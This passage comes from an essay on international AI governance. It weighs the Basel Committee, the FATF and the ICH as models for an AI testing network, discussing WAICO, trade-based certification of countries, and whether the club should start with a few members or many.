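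Banking rules also change more slowly than AI models. The Basel Committee published its draft of Basel III in December 2009, and the last members are due to apply it in 2027 or later. If companies release new models every six months, a six-year delay like the one China's banks got would span a dozen generations of models. A workable AI agreement would have to set the aim and leave the test for meeting it to a technical group that could revise it without asking every government. The money-laundering rules offer a partial precedent. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on monitoring how people use AI models, regulators adjust the thresholds for reporting payments over time, because the law does not fix them.

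China has already started a rival club for AI, whereas nobody set up a rival to the Basel Committee. Brazil is a founding member of the new organisation, WAICO, which is based in Shanghai. India and Nigeria do not appear in the AsiaOne or Xinhua reports, but neither report lists every signatory. A WAICO member loses less if the testing network turns it away or asks too much of it. This gives newcomers more bargaining power than Indonesia had in Basel, and may tempt the network to make entry easier.

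It could also make members more willing to leave. In *FATF Must Break Western 'Oligarchy,' UK Policy Center Warns*, the journalist Couvée reported on a RUSI paper based on a roundtable of current and former FATF delegates and officials. RUSI warned that the dominance of rich Western countries, and secrecy about how the FATF reaches decisions, could lead developing countries to walk out. That would be a drastic step because the FATF could put a country that left on one of its lists, whereas a country that left the testing network would face no such threat.

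Countries need not choose between the two organisations. Kazakhstan's president signed the Finnish and Norwegian call and also told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars compare AI with nuclear weapons, raises the possibility that AI will end up with many overlapping bodies instead of one central agency.

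### What would reward countries for complying

Countries had practical reasons to follow the three clubs' standards. Banks wanted branches abroad, drug companies wanted to use one trial in many countries, and the FATF could make foreign banks wary of a country that ignored it. AI has no comparable incentive yet. Some countries may also need the leading companies less than they think. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the UN scientific panel's advice that countries can adapt open-weight models to local needs at modest cost, using rented computing power and local data. A government that takes this advice can do without the network's approval.

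Trager and colleagues would use trade as the reward. They propose an International AI Organization that certifies countries, much as the FATF evaluates them. It would check whether a country has adopted common safety rules and whether its regulator enforces them, and the regulator would deal with the companies. Certified countries would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips. If a Brazilian firm's accounting software ran on a model from an uncertified country, Europe would refuse to import it. To keep selling there, the firm would switch to another model, and the uncertified country's developers would lose customers even in Brazil.

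In a stronger version, a country gets its certificate only if its own law contains the same trade bans. The bans would then apply automatically, whereas each government has to act for itself when the FATF calls for counter-measures. A government that wanted to exempt a friendly country would have to persuade the others to change the rules. The proposal cites a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that international treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims.

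The proposal would treat newcomers fairly well. The organisation could monitor companies on behalf of countries that lack inspectors. Its board might reserve places for the countries with the most advanced AI at the time, as the UN nuclear agency's board does for nuclear technology, so a country that caught up could gain a place. The ICH's founders, by contrast, hold permanent seats on its management committee even if their drug industries decline.

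Trager and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. If one of the largest markets left, others might follow. Countries might use the inspections to learn their rivals' secrets. Software, especially a model that people can download, is harder to stop at a border than goods. The proposal also presumed that countries with advanced AI would start to regulate developers at home, but by March 2026, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, the American government preferred to shield its industry from regulation.

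*The Pope and Anthropic agree* (Wagman, 2026) makes a similar case, drawing on Wagman's experience chairing the FATF's group on risk. She thinks finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control, because governments built nuclear weapons at sites that others could identify, while private companies build AI and sell it across borders, as banks do with loans. She proposes that panels of experts from government and industry judge countries and companies by results, since detailed technical rules would be out of date within months. Those that complied would get access to markets, and the others would face rising costs. She considers a deal between the United States and China essential, but thinks only a broader coalition such as the G20 could put lasting pressure on countries to show restraint.

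As evidence that such a system can work, she notes that more than 120 countries have adopted the FATF's framework for cryptocurrencies. But the African governments that rushed through laws under threat of sanctions found that rules are easier to adopt than to apply. The FATF has also been firmest with small countries, whereas an AI system would need to be firmest with the United States and China, where the most important developers are based.

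Others have suggested the clubs as models for particular AI bodies or rules. Shankar's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* argues that the G7 could build up its process for AI companies the way it created and expanded the FATF. *Scaling and Sustaining Standards* studies the Basel accords to inform future standards for AI and biosecurity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses FATF-style peer review as a way to align countries' rules on AI chips and cloud computing without a formal treaty. It also notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build and that AI may not allow that much time.

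*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows six tools from Basel III, including the extra capital that banks must hold when lending grows too fast. Safety requirements for AI developers would tighten when models improved quickly and relax in calmer periods. A public index would signal when to act, but the regulator would decide. The paper bases a developer's duties on how capable and widely used its models are, which spares small and open-source projects. Countries would then have less reason to bargain for national exemptions. The approach is safe only if somebody measures a model's abilities before the developer releases it.

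*Beyond Training* considers the FATF's system the closest precedent for monitoring how people use AI. Banks check each customer and report suspicious payments, and an AI company could do the same with requests to its models. The paper credits international coordination with containing attempts to evade money-laundering rules, for instance through transfers abroad or cryptocurrencies. The parallel fails for open-weight models, because a person can run one at home with no company in between to report suspicious use.

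Information might be easier to offer as a reward for joining than trade. At Bridgetown, according to Xinhua, Guterres said that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another. Members of the network could go further and share test results that are too sensitive to publish, such as which kinds of computer system a new model can break into. That would give governments a reason to join that a free model could not replace. But every member would have to trust each newcomer with the results, and that gets harder as the club grows.

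Donors could also use computing power as a reward, by reserving the shared regional pools proposed at Bridgetown for countries that adopt the network's guidance. This would be a bad idea in the poorest countries, which would need the computers to run the tests at all.

### Starting small or starting wide

Trager and colleagues propose that a core group design their organisation with advice from all UN members, while a few willing countries go ahead by themselves. A small group can agree sooner, and other countries have less reason to hold out for concessions if the club can start without them. This adds to the case that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made for starting with the keenest members. Starting small also helps with secrecy, because a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous details, which ten institutes can protect more easily than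 170.

Some AI companies also want a few countries, or just one, to lead. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants the United States to lead a body that would test frontier models for hacking skills, dangerous knowledge of biology and signs of deception. He has discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and competing companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation's work to make safety practices compatible across companies and countries. Developing countries would encounter the results of either effort much as they did Basel II, after most of the choices were final.

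A small club also has to include the right countries. The Basel Committee's founders supervised most of the large international banks of their time, so their rules covered most of the problem from the start. The testing network includes the United States but not China. In May 2026 OpenAI supported a body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

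Wilkinson and colleagues explain why a small club that includes the United States and China would be hard to form. The United States sees no need to bind its companies by international agreement when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. Such a club may therefore be harder to form than a large one without the two countries.

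Guterres wants broad membership from the start. In Shanghai in July he said that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In Bridgetown, Mottley argued that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, as 谭 reported. The case for broad membership is practical as well as moral, because a company could publish a dangerous model from any country with no rules, and the members of a small club would suffer along with everyone else.

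*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests the UN climate treaty as a precedent, because all countries take part in it but have different responsibilities. This could work for the costs of AI safety, which richer countries could largely pay. It would not work for testing models with public weights, because everyone would be only as safe as the club's weakest testing requirement allowed. A treaty body of this size would also be slow. If each of the roughly 170 governments at the Geneva dialogue had a veto, they would be unlikely to agree on a threshold for hacking ability before models had passed it.

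Wilkinson and colleagues expect little rapid progress until an AI crisis forces governments to act. They found that after the 2008 financial crisis, governments relied mostly on existing bodies, and countries outside the negotiations had to accept the results. Even the countries that joined the Basel Committee in 2009 did so after the 13 earlier members had chosen the main subjects. A developing country that wants a say in AI rules should therefore try to get in before a crisis.

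Even a crisis might not produce common rules for AI. The 2008 financial crisis hit all the major economies at once, and regulators soon understood how it had spread. An AI accident might harm only one country, and experts might disagree about the cause.

The network could prepare for a crisis before deciding who gets a vote. ICH observers may send experts to its working groups without promising to apply any guideline. The network could offer India, Brazil and Nigeria the same arrangement now, and pay for their travel and some of their staff. Their testers would then help write the hacking test, and could point out early which parts their institutes lacked the means to run.
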